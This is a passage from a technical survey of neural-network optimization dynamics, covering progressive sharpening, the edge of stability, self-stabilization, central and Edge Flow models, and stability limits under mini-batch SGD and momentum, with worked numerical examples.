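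The effect of width is less settled. Wider networks sharpened less under cross-entropy in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments, but Yoo and colleagues found no clear trend under squared error and left width out of their explanation.

### Why sharpness dips, pauses and climbs

Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2023), in *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, put a nonzero answer y into the catapult model. Let r = f − y be the error, and let m be the effective width, which equals the actual width under the NTK scaling and 1 under µP. For an input of length 1, the curvature changes at each step according to

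λ(t+1) = λ(t) + (ηr²/m)(ηλ(t) − 4f/r)

When y = 0, f and r are equal and the equation reduces to the catapult equation. When y is positive and the output f is positive but still smaller than y, r is negative, so the last bracket is positive and λ rises. If f is negative instead, f/r is positive, and λ falls as long as ηλ is small.

Many runs first move toward the point where all weights are zero. This point is a saddle, where the slope is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. Training slows near it, producing a plateau, then moves away as the weights grow in the right direction. Kalra and colleagues checked this in larger networks and found that the overall size of the weights fell and rose along with sharpness before training reached the edge of stability.

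The dip in the two-weight example has a different cause: the weights only grow, and sharpness falls because the residual part of the Hessian shrinks. Kalra and colleagues' λ doesn't show this fall because it is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and the residual part cancels out of that sum. An early dip in a real network could have either cause.

They also prove that their model can reach the edge of stability only if η is above √m/y. In the two-weight example, m is 1 and the condition becomes η > 1/y. The threshold 2/η is then below 2y, the sharpness of the flattest solution, so no solution is stable. Large m makes the condition harder to meet, which explains why wide networks under the NTK scaling may never reach the edge. In experiments on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, networks were more likely to reach it when they had smaller initial weights or a scaling closer to µP, as the condition predicts.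 One network with large initial weights had not reached it even when the loss was below 0.00001.

At the edge, however, the model's loss goes up and down but doesn't fall over the long run as it does in real networks. Kalra and colleagues attribute this to the model having only two variables. A real network can keep improving along its stable directions while it oscillates along the steep ones.

### Sharpening without a neural network

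The product uv is a quadratic function of its parameters. In *Second-order regression models exhibit progressive sharpening to the edge of stability*, Agarwala, Pedregosa and Pennington (2022) asked whether this alone can make sharpness rise, without layers or other network structure. They drew the initial errors and the model's first and second derivatives at random, then followed the top Gauss-Newton eigenvalue under gradient flow. They proved that, in the limit of many examples and parameters, the eigenvalue's expected rate of change is zero at the first instant, but its expected second time derivative is positive and proportional to the variance of the initial errors. The eigenvalue therefore tends to curve upward, more strongly when the initial errors are larger. The theorem covers only that first instant, but in simulations with finite steps, when the initial errors were large enough,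 the eigenvalue went on to rise and settle near 2/η.

A second theorem covers training to the end for a model with two parameters and one training example. If the matrix of the output's second derivatives has eigenvalues 1 and −ε, with ε small, some starting points and learning rates lead to a final curvature that is below 2/η by an amount of order ε. With eigenvalues 1 and −1, as in the uv example, Agarwala and colleagues find no edge of stability, but Kalra and colleagues do. The two groups seem to define the term differently. Agarwala and colleagues require the error to go to zero while the curvature stays near 2/η, whereas Kalra and colleagues accept an oscillation that never ends.

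Agarwala and colleagues then tested the quadratic assumption on a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. They replaced the network's outputs with a quadratic approximation around the initial weights and trained that. The approximation matched the real network's curvature early on but did not reproduce the sharpening. Random quadratic models can sharpen, but the sharpening in this network depended on terms that a quadratic approximation leaves out.

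### When sharpening shows up

Besides their tanh network, Lee and Lee trained a convolutional network and a small vision Transformer for 200,000 steps at each of many learning rates. They claim that progressive sharpening occurs only when sharpness settles above its initial value. In all three architectures, final sharpness first fell as the learning rate η increased, then rose, and at the highest rates fell again in proportion to 1/η.

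The claim holds for the net change over a run, but sharpness can also dip and then recover only partly, ending below its initial value. The low-rate regime is probably due in part to the fixed number of steps. At a tiny learning rate, 200,000 steps cover little training time, and the loss in those runs had barely changed, so the runs may have ended during the early dip.

Below the edge of stability, each architecture has its own sharpness curve, largely regardless of the optimizer. This fits the solvable models, in which sharpness rises even under gradient flow, but it doesn't explain why a given architecture has its particular curve.

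### What remains unexplained

In the September 2025 version of their paper on central flows, Cohen and colleagues still write that progressive sharpening "remains theoretically unexplained". That seems right for practical networks. The solvable models give a good reason to expect sharpening when small weights must grow to fit the data, and they predict its size for deep linear networks. None of them predicts the sharpness curve of a nonlinear network from its architecture, initial weights and data.

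Growing weights do not easily explain why sharpness rises in networks with batch normalization. Scaling up the weights just before a normalization layer leaves the output essentially unchanged and makes the loss flatter along those weights. Yet sharpness still rose several hundredfold in the VGG-11 with batch normalization, so something other than the overall size of those weights must be changing.

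Classification losses give sharpness another way to rise. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) proves that sharpness rises past 2/η, from suitable starting points, in a two-neuron network with three training examples. In the region where the network can classify all three correctly, training amounts to logistic regression on features that stay fixed except when a neuron switches on or off. Between switches, the curvature rises when an example moves closer to the decision boundary, where the factor p(1 − p) is largest, and not because growing weights enlarge the features.

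A more general argument, from *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, applies to any smooth loss with a lower bound. Let E be the sum of the squared step lengths in a run, and average the curvature along each step, giving longer steps more weight in proportion to their squared length. Litman shows that this average equals

2/η − 2(initial loss − final loss)/E

The total fall in the loss is limited, so if E keeps growing, the average must approach 2/η. But during the smooth early phase, E is only about η times the fall in the loss, so the two terms nearly cancel and the formula doesn't explain why sharpness starts to climb.

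## Why training does not diverge: predicting the averaged path

At the edge of stability, progressive sharpening keeps raising the curvature, so something must keep lowering it before the oscillation grows out of control. In *Self-Stabilization*, Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023) traced this reduction to the oscillation itself.

### How an oscillation lowers sharpness

Suppose the parameters oscillate around a point w̄. Let u be the top eigenvector of the Hessian at w̄, S the sharpness there and x the current displacement along u. Gradient descent uses the gradient at w̄ + xu, which a Taylor expansion splits into three parts:

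∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The term xSu is the pull back toward the centre. On a quadratic loss, it would be the only term added to ∇L(w̄). When S exceeds 2/η, this pull overshoots and the oscillation grows. But x changes sign at every step, so the pull nearly cancels over two steps.

The term ½x²∇S, where ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness, does not cancel because x² is positive on both sides of the valley. Each step against the loss gradient therefore includes a small step against ∇S, as if gradient descent were also minimizing sharpness with a step size of ½ηx². This effect is negligible while the oscillation is small, but it quadruples each time the oscillation doubles.

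This term comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which a quadratic approximation leaves out. The curvature along the eigenvector u is uᵀHu, and if u is held fixed, the third derivatives describe how this curvature changes as the parameters move. The eigenvector also turns, but because it is the direction of greatest curvature, a slight turn barely changes uᵀHu. This argument requires that the largest eigenvalue not be repeated.

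### One cycle in numbers

A loss with three parameters is enough to show the mechanism:

L = ½yx² − cy − dz

Here x is the position across a valley, z is the position along its floor and y is the curvature of its walls. On the floor, where x = 0, the sharpness is y. The term −cy makes the loss fall as y rises, which produces progressive sharpening. Gradient descent moves the three parameters as follows:

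x(t+1) = (1 − ηy(t)) x(t)

y(t+1) = y(t) + η(c − ½x(t)²)

z(t+1) = z(t) + ηd

With η = 0.01 and c = 0.0005, the stability threshold is 200, and y rises when x² is below 0.001 and falls when x² is above it. If we start at the threshold with x = 0.001, one cycle looks like this:

| Step (approximate) | Sharpness y | Size of x | Added to the loss by the oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200.000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
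| 11,800 | 200.054 | 0.032 | 0.10 |
| 14,700 | 200.000 | 0.095 | 0.91 |
| 17,600 | 199.946 | 0.032 | 0.10 |
| 29,400 | 200.000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

Sharpness rises at first because the oscillation is too small to stop it. While sharpness is above the threshold, the oscillation grows, and after 11,800 steps it is large enough to make sharpness fall. The oscillation keeps growing until sharpness is back at 200. By then it is so large that it pushes sharpness well below the threshold, where the oscillation shrinks and the cycle can start again.

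Meanwhile, z moves by ηd at every step, regardless of x and y. With d = 0.1, this lowers the loss by 0.0001 per step. Between steps 11,800 and 14,700, the oscillation adds about 0.8 to the loss while the movement in z lowers it by only 0.3, so the loss rises. Over the whole cycle, the oscillation returns to its initial size and the loss falls by about 2.9.

A larger initial oscillation makes the cycle milder because it takes less time to grow large enough to stop the rise in sharpness. When x starts at 0.01 instead of 0.001, sharpness overshoots by 0.026 instead of 0.054, and the oscillation never adds more than 0.37 to the loss.

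### From the example to neural networks

For a general loss, let s = S − 2/η be the amount by which sharpness exceeds the threshold. Damian and colleagues derive the same kind of cycle:

x(t+1) ≈ −(1 + ηs(t)) x(t)

s(t+1) ≈ s(t) + η(α − ½βx(t)²)

The constant α = ⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ measures how strongly descending the loss raises sharpness, and β = ‖∇S‖² measures how strongly the oscillation lowers it. The two effects balance when |x| = √(2α/β). After a change of variables, the equations for x and sharpness become those of a predator-prey model, with the oscillation as predator and sharpness as prey. In continuous time, a conserved quantity keeps every cycle the same size, but in the networks that Damian and colleagues trained, the cycles shrank toward the balance point.

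Damian and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, gradient descent stays close to a constrained path for on the order of 1/(η√α) steps. The constrained path takes the same gradient steps but, after each one, moves to the nearest point where sharpness is at most 2/η and the loss has no slope along u. One cycle also takes on the order of 1/(η√α) steps, so the theorem does not cover a whole training run. It assumes progressive sharpening rather than explaining it, and allows only one eigenvalue near the threshold.

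The predictions nonetheless held over longer stretches when squared error was used to train a small fully connected network and a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a two-layer Transformer to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The distance to gradient flow grew steadily, while the distance to the constrained path levelled off at about √(2α/β). Some other runs, especially with logistic loss, violated an assumption about fourth derivatives and needed a more general version of the equations.

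Self-stabilization may also explain why learning-rate warmup works. If the initial learning rate puts 2/η far below the current sharpness, the parameters may diverge before the oscillation can lower the sharpness enough. Raising the learning rate gradually keeps the sharpness from exceeding 2/η by much, so each increase lowers the sharpness a little. Damian and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation but do not test it.

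### Deriving the central flow

Following each oscillation becomes much harder once several eigenvalues reach the threshold, because the oscillations affect one another and often become chaotic. In their work on central flows, Cohen and colleagues therefore set out to predict only the time-averaged path.

Take one unstable direction and write the parameters as w̄ + xu, where x averages to zero. Averaging the gradient expansion over the oscillation removes xSu and leaves ∇L(w̄) + ½σ²∇S, where σ² is the average of x². With one gradient step as the unit of time, the averaged path w then follows

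dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

The variance σ² is still unknown. By the chain rule, sharpness changes along this path at the rate

dS/dt = η⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ − ½ησ²‖∇S‖²

Cohen and colleagues require this rate to be zero, since experiments show sharpness staying near 2/η. Only one value of σ² satisfies the requirement:

σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

This is 2α/β, the square of the balance point in the predator-prey equations. Putting it back into the equation for w gives

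dw/dt = −η[∇L − (⟨∇S, ∇L⟩/‖∇S‖²) ∇S]

The bracket is the loss gradient with its component along ∇S removed. The central flow is therefore gradient flow restricted to directions that don't change the sharpness. If ordinary gradient flow would lower the sharpness, σ² is zero and the central flow returns to it.

In the three-parameter example, ∇S points along y and has length 1, and on the valley floor −∇L has components c along y and d along z. The formula gives σ² = 2c = 0.001. The projection removes c and keeps d, so the averaged y stays at 200 while z advances at full speed. In the table, y ends the cycle where it began, so ½x² must have averaged exactly c, which agrees with the formula.

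The derivation assumes that sharpness plateaus, so it doesn't explain why. Self-stabilization explains the plateau, and the central flow uses this mechanism to predict where training goes. The prediction depends on the size of the oscillation only through its average square. Gradient descent lowers sharpness in bursts, when the oscillation is large, whereas the central flow applies the same average force continuously.

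### Several unstable directions

With several eigenvalues at 2/η, a matrix Σ replaces σ². It holds the variance of the oscillation along each unstable direction and the covariances between them. The central flow becomes

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½∇⟨H(w), Σ⟩]

where ⟨H, Σ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two matrices, and the gradient acts on H with Σ held fixed. Cohen and colleagues impose three conditions. No eigenvalue of the Hessian may rise above 2/η, Σ may only involve directions whose curvature equals 2/η, and no variance may be negative. Together these determine Σ at each moment.

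When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, the central flow still follows the steepest descent direction that, to first order, stays inside the stable region, where sharpness is at most 2/η. Eigenvalues can join or leave this group. With k eigenvalues in the group, each step needs k(k+1)/2 third-derivative calculations, so the computation grows quickly with k. Cohen and colleagues regard the central flow as a tool for theory, and it is feasible only for small networks on small datasets.

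### A measure of progress hidden in the loss curve

The central flow splits the training loss into two parts. Every oscillating direction has curvature 2/η, so the average loss at the actual parameters is

average L ≈ L(w(t)) + tr Σ/η

where tr Σ is the total variance of the oscillation. In the example, the second term is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. This is the height of the valley walls at the places where gradient descent evaluates the loss, and it says nothing about how far the run has come along the floor.

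The first term, the loss along the central flow, never increases. With one unstable direction, it falls at a rate of η times the squared length of the projected gradient. Gradient flow from the same point would lower the loss at least as fast, because it uses the whole gradient. In the example, the rate is ηd² for the central flow and η(c² + d²) for gradient flow. The difference is the progress that would have come from entering sharper regions.

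Cohen and colleagues compare the loss along the central flow to the loss after lowering the learning rate, or at a running average of the parameters, because the oscillation adds to the loss during training. In the example, it adds 0.1 on average. Halving η to 0.005 when y = 200 makes the factor 1 − ηy zero, which removes the oscillation and the loss it added in one step.

The gradient norm is just as misleading as the raw loss. At the edge of stability, most of the gradient points across the valley and cancels over successive steps, so the norm can be large even when progress is slow.

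A larger learning rate speeds up movement along the central flow but shrinks the stable region, so the loss falls fastest at an intermediate learning rate.

### Tests on practical networks

Cohen and colleagues tested the central flow on six architectures, each with both squared-error and cross-entropy loss. A convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision Transformer learned to classify 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes. An LSTM (an older kind of sequence network), a Transformer and Mamba (a more recent alternative to the Transformer) learned to sort sequences of eight numbers. They first ran gradient descent for 10 to 15 steps, then started gradient descent, the central flow and gradient flow from the same parameters.

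The central flow generally stayed close to gradient descent in parameter space, while gradient flow moved further and further away once training reached the edge of stability. In a vision Transformer with η = 0.01, sharpness reached the threshold of 200 around step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached it around step 3,600. Just after the first crossing, the central flow was briefly less accurate than gradient flow, because it immediately began to hold sharpness down while the real oscillation was still too small to do so. Later, with three eigenvalues at the threshold, the central flow predicted the variance of the oscillation along each of the three directions, even though the oscillations looked erratic.

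The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the network's outputs on individual test examples. Matching the outputs is a stricter test than matching the loss curve, because two networks can have similar losses but different outputs.

Earlier theory modelled the effect of gradient descent's finite steps by adding (η/4)‖∇L‖² to the loss that gradient flow minimizes. Cohen and colleagues tried this correction on a convolutional network. Below the threshold, where plain gradient flow was already accurate, it helped slightly, but at the edge of stability it failed. Most of the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow therefore comes from the oscillation and its effect on curvature.

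### Where the prediction fails

The central flow becomes a less accurate approximation as the learning rate rises. At very large rates, gradient descent sometimes diverges in the middle of training, which the central flow never does. The approximation is also less accurate after extreme spikes, and it gets worse as smooth activation functions are replaced by ReLU units, which have kinks. It tends to be more accurate with squared error than with cross-entropy, for reasons that Cohen and colleagues could not fully explain.

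A further problem is that third derivatives are not always enough. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, give a one-parameter example that shows why:

L(w) = ½Sw² − ¼Qw⁴

The curvature is S at the centre and falls as w moves away from it. The third derivative at the centre is zero, so the self-stabilization term vanishes. Gradient descent can still settle into a steady oscillation between the two points where w² = (S − 2/η)/Q. With η = 0.01, S = 210 and Q = 1,000, w alternates between 0.1 and −0.1. The oscillation stops growing because the curvature is lower away from the centre, even though the sharpness at the centre stays at 210, above the threshold of 2/η = 200.

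If the walls instead steepen with height, sharpness at the centre can settle below 2/η. In both cases the central flow applies the wrong amount of sharpness reduction, and the error builds up. Cohen and colleagues found that batch normalization often produces walls of these kinds, so their ResNet uses group normalization, which does not depend on the other examples in the batch.

### Edge Flow: recovering the overshoot

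The central flow stops sharpness at exactly 2/η, whereas in gradient descent sharpness overshoots and then swings around the threshold. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, reproduces these swings by giving the size of the oscillation its own equation. The model has three moving parts: the centre w̄, the direction u and the size x. The centre and the size follow

dw̄/dt = −½[∇L(w̄ + xu) + ∇L(w̄ − xu)]

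dx/dt = (S(w̄) − 2/η) x

while u turns toward the top eigenvector. Here a gradient step takes η units of time. Since x needs time to grow after sharpness crosses the threshold, sharpness overshoots as it does in the table. Nothing in the equations forces sharpness to stay at 2/η. Averaging the gradients at the two ends of the oscillation brings in the sharpness-reducing term automatically, without computing third derivatives.

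Each update requires two gradients and one Hessian-vector product, so the version that uses the least compute still needs about three times as much as gradient descent. Marion tested Edge Flow on a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision Transformer, with both losses, again on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. It tracked gradient descent in all six cases and reproduced the overshoot and the damped swings, although their timing was sometimes off. Marion ran the central flow only for the convolutional network with squared error. In that case, Edge Flow and the central flow stayed closer to each other than either did to gradient descent, which suggests that the overshoot has little effect on where training ends up.

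The overshoot matters more for loss spikes. In a small network trained on 400 images, Marion found that moving the centre in finer steps suppressed the spike at the onset of the edge of stability without changing the threshold. At η = 0.4, gradient descent diverged within a few steps, but Edge Flow with four substeps per gradient step trained stably. Starting from a larger oscillation also reduced the spike, as it does in the three-parameter example. Marion suggests taking smaller steps near the onset, or adding a little noise along the top eigenvector, but has not tried either in large-scale training.

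### A regime where the central flow is the limit

Cohen and colleagues averaged over the oscillation without specifying how long to average or when averaging is justified. In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Berthier (2026) answers both questions for losses of the form g + εh, where g is a valley with steep walls and a level floor, ε is a small positive number, and εh is a gentle slope.

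The dynamics then have three distinct timescales. The parameters cross the valley at every step, a self-stabilization cycle takes on the order of 1/√ε steps, and movement along the floor takes on the order of 1/ε steps. The three-parameter example shows the same separation if we treat c as ε. The sign of x flips at every step and a cycle takes about 29,000 steps, while gradient flow would need 200,000 steps to raise the sharpness by 1. As ε goes to zero, the swings around the floor shrink in proportion to √ε, leaving the central flow. The average that defines σ² is taken over whole self-stabilization cycles.

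This derivation is systematic but still not a proof, because it matches terms of equal size in ε without bounding the remainder. It also assumes that the limiting path stays where sharpness is at most 2/η, and Berthier shows that this can fail. If the loss has no slope across the valley, x can shrink to nearly zero before sharpness reaches the threshold, leaving almost no oscillation to limit sharpness.

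The three-parameter example has this weakness, which is why the table starts at the threshold. If y started at 190, x would initially shrink by 10% per step, while y would take two million steps to reach 200. By then x would be zero to machine precision, and sharpness would keep rising past the threshold. Berthier conjectures that the central flow needs a persistent push across the valley, which could come from a slope, noise or rounding error.

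The analysis also explains why training looks more erratic once a second eigenvalue reaches the threshold. With one unstable direction, an oscillation of constant size can balance progressive sharpening. With several, the required Σ usually contains independent variation in more than one direction, which a single back-and-forth movement cannot produce. The oscillation has to keep changing direction and size to match Σ on average. In a small network on CIFAR-10, Berthier saw the fluctuations die down with one eigenvalue at the threshold, then settle at a larger size when a second reached it. Why they die down in neural networks is still an open question, since in Berthier's two-parameter model they can shrink or grow depending on the shape of the valley.

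The competing models mostly differ in how much they average. Rod flow, the model for which Regis and Chewi devised their one-parameter example, treats two consecutive positions as the ends of a rod and averages only over the step-by-step flips. Marion found that the original version missed the onset of the edge of stability. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, corrected it and showed that averaging rod flow over the self-stabilization cycles gives the central flow. They derived both from a single function of two consecutive positions:

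L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

Its stationary points are the positions where gradient descent does not move and the pairs of positions between which it alternates forever. The same approach gave central flows for momentum and Adam. The original work on central flows covered neither, though it did include RMSProp, which is similar to Adam but has no momentum.

All of these models describe full-batch training. With mini-batches, random sampling also moves the parameters from side to side, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that a single smooth path would still describe where the parameters go. They suggest that a flow might instead predict quantities such as the loss curve or the network's outputs.

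## Mini-batch training: a limit that is not set by sharpness alone

In mini-batch training, sharpness usually levels off below 2/η, if it levels off at all. In *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026) trained a small tanh network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01, so 2/η was 200. Sharpness settled at about 208 with full batches, 207 with batches of 1,000 images and 191 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, it fell much more, from 202 with full batches to 131 with batches of 50. Larger learning rates also lower the plateau, as they do in full-batch training.

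Even when sharpness plateaus below 2/η, SGD still seems to run close to a stability limit, which depends on batch size. Cohen and colleagues found that an SGD step sometimes raises the full training loss even when averaged over the choice of batch, whereas a step from the same point with a smaller learning rate or a larger batch would consistently lower it. They add that any general account of SGD must reproduce the full-batch result when the batch is the whole dataset.

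### Why varying curvature lowers the limit

Each mini-batch has its own loss, gradient and Hessian. For a single parameter, let x be its distance from a minimum that all batches share. A step on a batch with curvature a multiplies x by 1 − ηa.

Suppose half the batches have curvature 0 and half have curvature 200. The average is 100, so full-batch gradient descent would be stable up to η = 0.02. At η = 0.015, a batch with curvature 0 leaves x unchanged, and a batch with curvature 200 multiplies it by −2. The average of x halves in size at every step, but only because positive and negative values cancel. The average of x² grows by a factor of (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 at every step.

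For this reason, researchers usually ask whether the average squared distance stays bounded, a property called mean-square stability. Here it requires the average of (1 − ηa)² to be at most 1. If the curvature has mean m and variance v across batches, the condition is

(1 − ηm)² + η²v ≤ 1, or equivalently m + v/m ≤ 2/η

Full-batch training requires only m ≤ 2/η. In the example, m is 100 and v is 10,000, so the largest stable learning rate for mini-batch training is 0.01, half the full-batch limit of 0.02.

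So a minimum can be stable for gradient descent but not for SGD. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) describes a run that switched to SGD when gradient descent had almost converged. The parameters left the minimum they had been approaching and ended up at another with a slightly lower test error.

### The break-even point

Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, gave the first systematic account of how this limit shapes a whole training run. They applied the mean-square condition along the top eigenvector of the Hessian. If the curvature of single examples in that direction has variance s², then batches of b examples drawn from a dataset of N have curvature variance

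v = s²(N − b) / (b(N − 1))

The mini-batch noise term in the stability condition is about s²/b for small batches and zero for the full batch, where s² is the variance of the curvature across examples and b is the batch size. "The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks" assumes that sharpness rises while training is stable along the top eigenvector of the Hessian and falls when it is unstable. The break-even point is the first moment at which the stability condition holds with equality. With a larger learning rate or a smaller batch, training reaches this point earlier and at a lower sharpness. The paper therefore predicts that such runs will have a lower peak sharpness and a lower peak in the largest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance, which measures how much the gradients of single examples differ.

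In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using a learning rate of η = 0.1 instead of 0.01 lowered peak sharpness from 211 to 26 and the peak of the largest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance from 3.30 to 0.68. Smaller batches also lowered the peaks. The peaks came early, near 60% training accuracy, and some steps began to raise the training loss as the gradient covariance approached its peak. The predictions about gradient covariance also held in a ResNet-32, an LSTM trained on film reviews, a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and a DenseNet trained on ImageNet. For BERT and the DenseNet, Jastrzębski and colleagues varied only the learning rate.

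Both sharpness peaks are slightly above 2/η (200 and 20 at these learning rates), although the theory puts the limit at or below 2/η. The excess may come from estimating the Hessian on about 5% of the training images, since the top eigenvalue for a random subset is on average at least as large as for the full set. The experiments show whether changing the learning rate or batch size raises or lowers sharpness, but not where the limit is. Cohen and colleagues likewise saw no evidence that mini-batch training stays at the limit given by this condition.

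### Batch sharpness

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for a quantity that settles at 2/η whatever the batch size. Let g and H be the gradient and Hessian of the loss on one random batch. Their batch sharpness is

average of gᵀHg / average of ‖g‖²

with both averages taken over batches. It measures the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. To second order, a step changes the loss on the batch that produced it by −η‖g‖² + ½η²gᵀHg. The average of this change is zero when batch sharpness equals 2/η. Above that level, the average step raises the loss even on its own batch.

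They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 units, a five-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-14 on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. They also trained on 32,000 CIFAR-10 images and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Over a range of batch sizes and learning rates, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed near that value, while sharpness usually settled lower. They call this regime the edge of stochastic stability.

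A ratio equal to 2/η does not prove that curvature limits training. Mini-batch noise keeps the parameters oscillating even on a quadratic with low curvature. Andreyev and Beneventano show that, under these oscillations, a similar ratio with the full-batch Hessian in the numerator and the squared full-batch gradient in the denominator is close to 2/η at any stable learning rate. In a real network, that ratio stayed near 2/η for most of training, including while sharpness was still rising.

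They therefore changed the settings in the middle of runs. Raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch caused a catapult, with a spike in the loss, only if batch sharpness had already reached 2/η. Lowering the learning rate or enlarging the batch let sharpening resume. The batch-size test is more informative because changing the batch size does not itself change the full-batch loss or its sharpness. If sharpness alone set the limit, a smaller batch should not have destabilized training.

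However, after a cut in the learning rate, sharpness settled lower than in a run that used the smaller rate from the start. When the learning rate decays, final sharpness therefore depends on the run's history as well as its final learning rate. All of these experiments trained image classifiers with plain SGD, mostly at a constant learning rate.

### How gradient noise opens a gap

Batch sharpness is not enough to predict where sharpness itself will settle. Liao and colleagues derive that level by adding gradient noise to the theory of self-stabilization. In the full-batch theory, the oscillation x along the top eigenvector balances progressive sharpening when the average of x² is 2α/‖∇S‖², where ∇S is the gradient of sharpness and α is the strength of progressive sharpening.

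With mini-batches, each step also gives x a random push. If s is sharpness minus 2/η and σ² is the variance of the mini-batch gradient along the top eigenvector, then

next average of x² ≈ (1 + ηs)² × current average of x² + η²σ²

Noise now supplies part of the oscillation. The average of x² can stay at its balance value only if the first term shrinks it a little at each step, so s must be negative. Solving for s puts sharpness below 2/η by approximately

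ησ²‖∇S‖² / (4α)

The three-parameter valley used earlier to illustrate self-stabilization has α = 0.0005, ‖∇S‖ = 1 and η = 0.01. Noise with variance 1 across that valley would lower the average sharpness from 200 to about 195.

Since σ² is inversely proportional to batch size, the gap should be too. In the tanh network, the gap shrank roughly as b^(−1.27) for batches of 50 to 1,000 images, while the measured noise variance shrank as b^(−1.21). This close match supports the proportions in the formula more than the absolute size it predicts, which depends heavily on how one measures α. The derivation also assumes moderate noise and only one eigenvalue near the threshold.

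Andreyev and Beneventano, by contrast, found no power law relating the gap to batch size. The results may differ partly because they measured the gap from 2/η, whereas Liao and colleagues measured it from the full-batch plateau of 208. With batches of 1,000, sharpness in the tanh network was above 2/η, so the gap measured from 2/η would be negative and could not follow a power law.

The two groups also disagree about whether gradient noise is enough to keep sharpness below 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano compared SGD at batch size 16 with full-batch gradient descent plus artificial noise. Randomly reweighting the examples, which varies both the gradient and the Hessian, kept sharpness well below 2/η, but adding Gaussian noise to the gradient alone did not. They conclude that variation in the Hessian is essential, yet the formula for the gap contains only gradient noise. Their Gaussian noise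 was either equal in all directions or matched to SGD's noise one parameter at a time, so it may have put too little variance along the top eigenvector. Adding noise only along that eigenvector would be a better test.

### Slower sharpening and a limit on total curvature

Small batches may also slow the rise in sharpness before it reaches any limit. Agarwala and Pennington (2024) call this conservative sharpening in *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability*. In their simulations of random quadratic models like those described earlier, small batches made the top eigenvalue grow faster at first but level off sooner. Their analysis of the first steps suggests that this slowing is stronger for larger eigenvalues.

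If small batches hold back the largest eigenvalues most, the many moderate ones matter more for stability. For squared error and a linearized network, Agarwala and Pennington derive a measure of noise that is approximately

K ≈ (η/b) Σ λᵢ/(2 − ηλᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian. The average squared error grows without bound when K exceeds 1. If b of the eigenvalues equal 1/η, their terms alone add up to 1, even though sharpness is only half of 2/η. When every eigenvalue is far below 2/η, the condition K < 1 says that their sum must stay below 2b/η. For batches of one example this is 2/η, the same bound on total curvature that *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives for the minima that SGD tends to select.

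Agarwala and Pennington trained a fully connected network on 2,500 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, one example per step. At intermediate learning rates, K rose above 1, then fell once and settled below 1, without the rapid oscillation seen at the edge of stability in full-batch training. Across small batch sizes, the final training loss was lowest when K ended between about 0.6 and 0.8, and sharpness was a poor predictor of that loss. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with momentum and a cosine schedule, test error was lowest when the median estimate of K was between 0.4 and 0.8.

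Small-batch training may therefore work best somewhat below its limit. Agarwala and Pennington suggest that noise near the limit slows progress in every direction, whereas the edge of stability in full-batch training slows it in only one. Their evidence is strongest for squared error, and on ImageNet with cross-entropy their approximation captured only some of the behaviour.

### Momentum reverses its effect

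In full-batch training, Polyak momentum raises the stability threshold. With small batches it lowers the limit. For one parameter with mean curvature m and variance v across batches, the mean-square condition that Andreyev and colleagues derive can be written as

m/(1 + β) + v/(m(1 − β)) ≤ 2/η

With momentum β = 0.9 and the curvatures of 0 and 200 from the earlier example, the largest stable learning rate falls from 0.01 to 0.0019. If every batch had curvature 100, momentum would instead raise it from 0.02 to 0.038. Overshooting reverses direction at every step, so successive gradients partly cancel in the momentum term. Random pushes do not cancel this way, so momentum accumulates them.

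In networks trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, batch sharpness settled near 2(1 − β)/η for batches of up to 16, and near the full-batch threshold of 2(1 + β)/η for large batches. At β = 0.9, the two levels differ by a factor of 19. According to Andreyev and colleagues, much practical CIFAR-10 training falls between them.

For small batches, the limit depends mainly on η/(1 − β), so raising β from 0.9 to 0.95 has about the same effect on stability as doubling the learning rate. The loss spiked when this change was made in the middle of a run with batches of 16. SGD with η = 0.01 and momentum with η = 0.001 and β = 0.9 reached about the same sharpness, though by different paths. For Adam, *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports a rescaled batch sharpness of 2.8/η to 4.3/η over a tenfold range of learning rates, but does not establish where the stability limit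 lies.

### What should count as the edge?

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) object that batch sharpness does not reduce to the original definition of sharpness when the batch is the whole dataset. In that case, batch sharpness is the curvature along the full gradient, which equals sharpness only if the gradient points along the top eigenvector. For example, on a quadratic with curvatures 20 and 1, if the gradient has equal components in both directions, batch sharpness is 10.5 while sharpness is 20.

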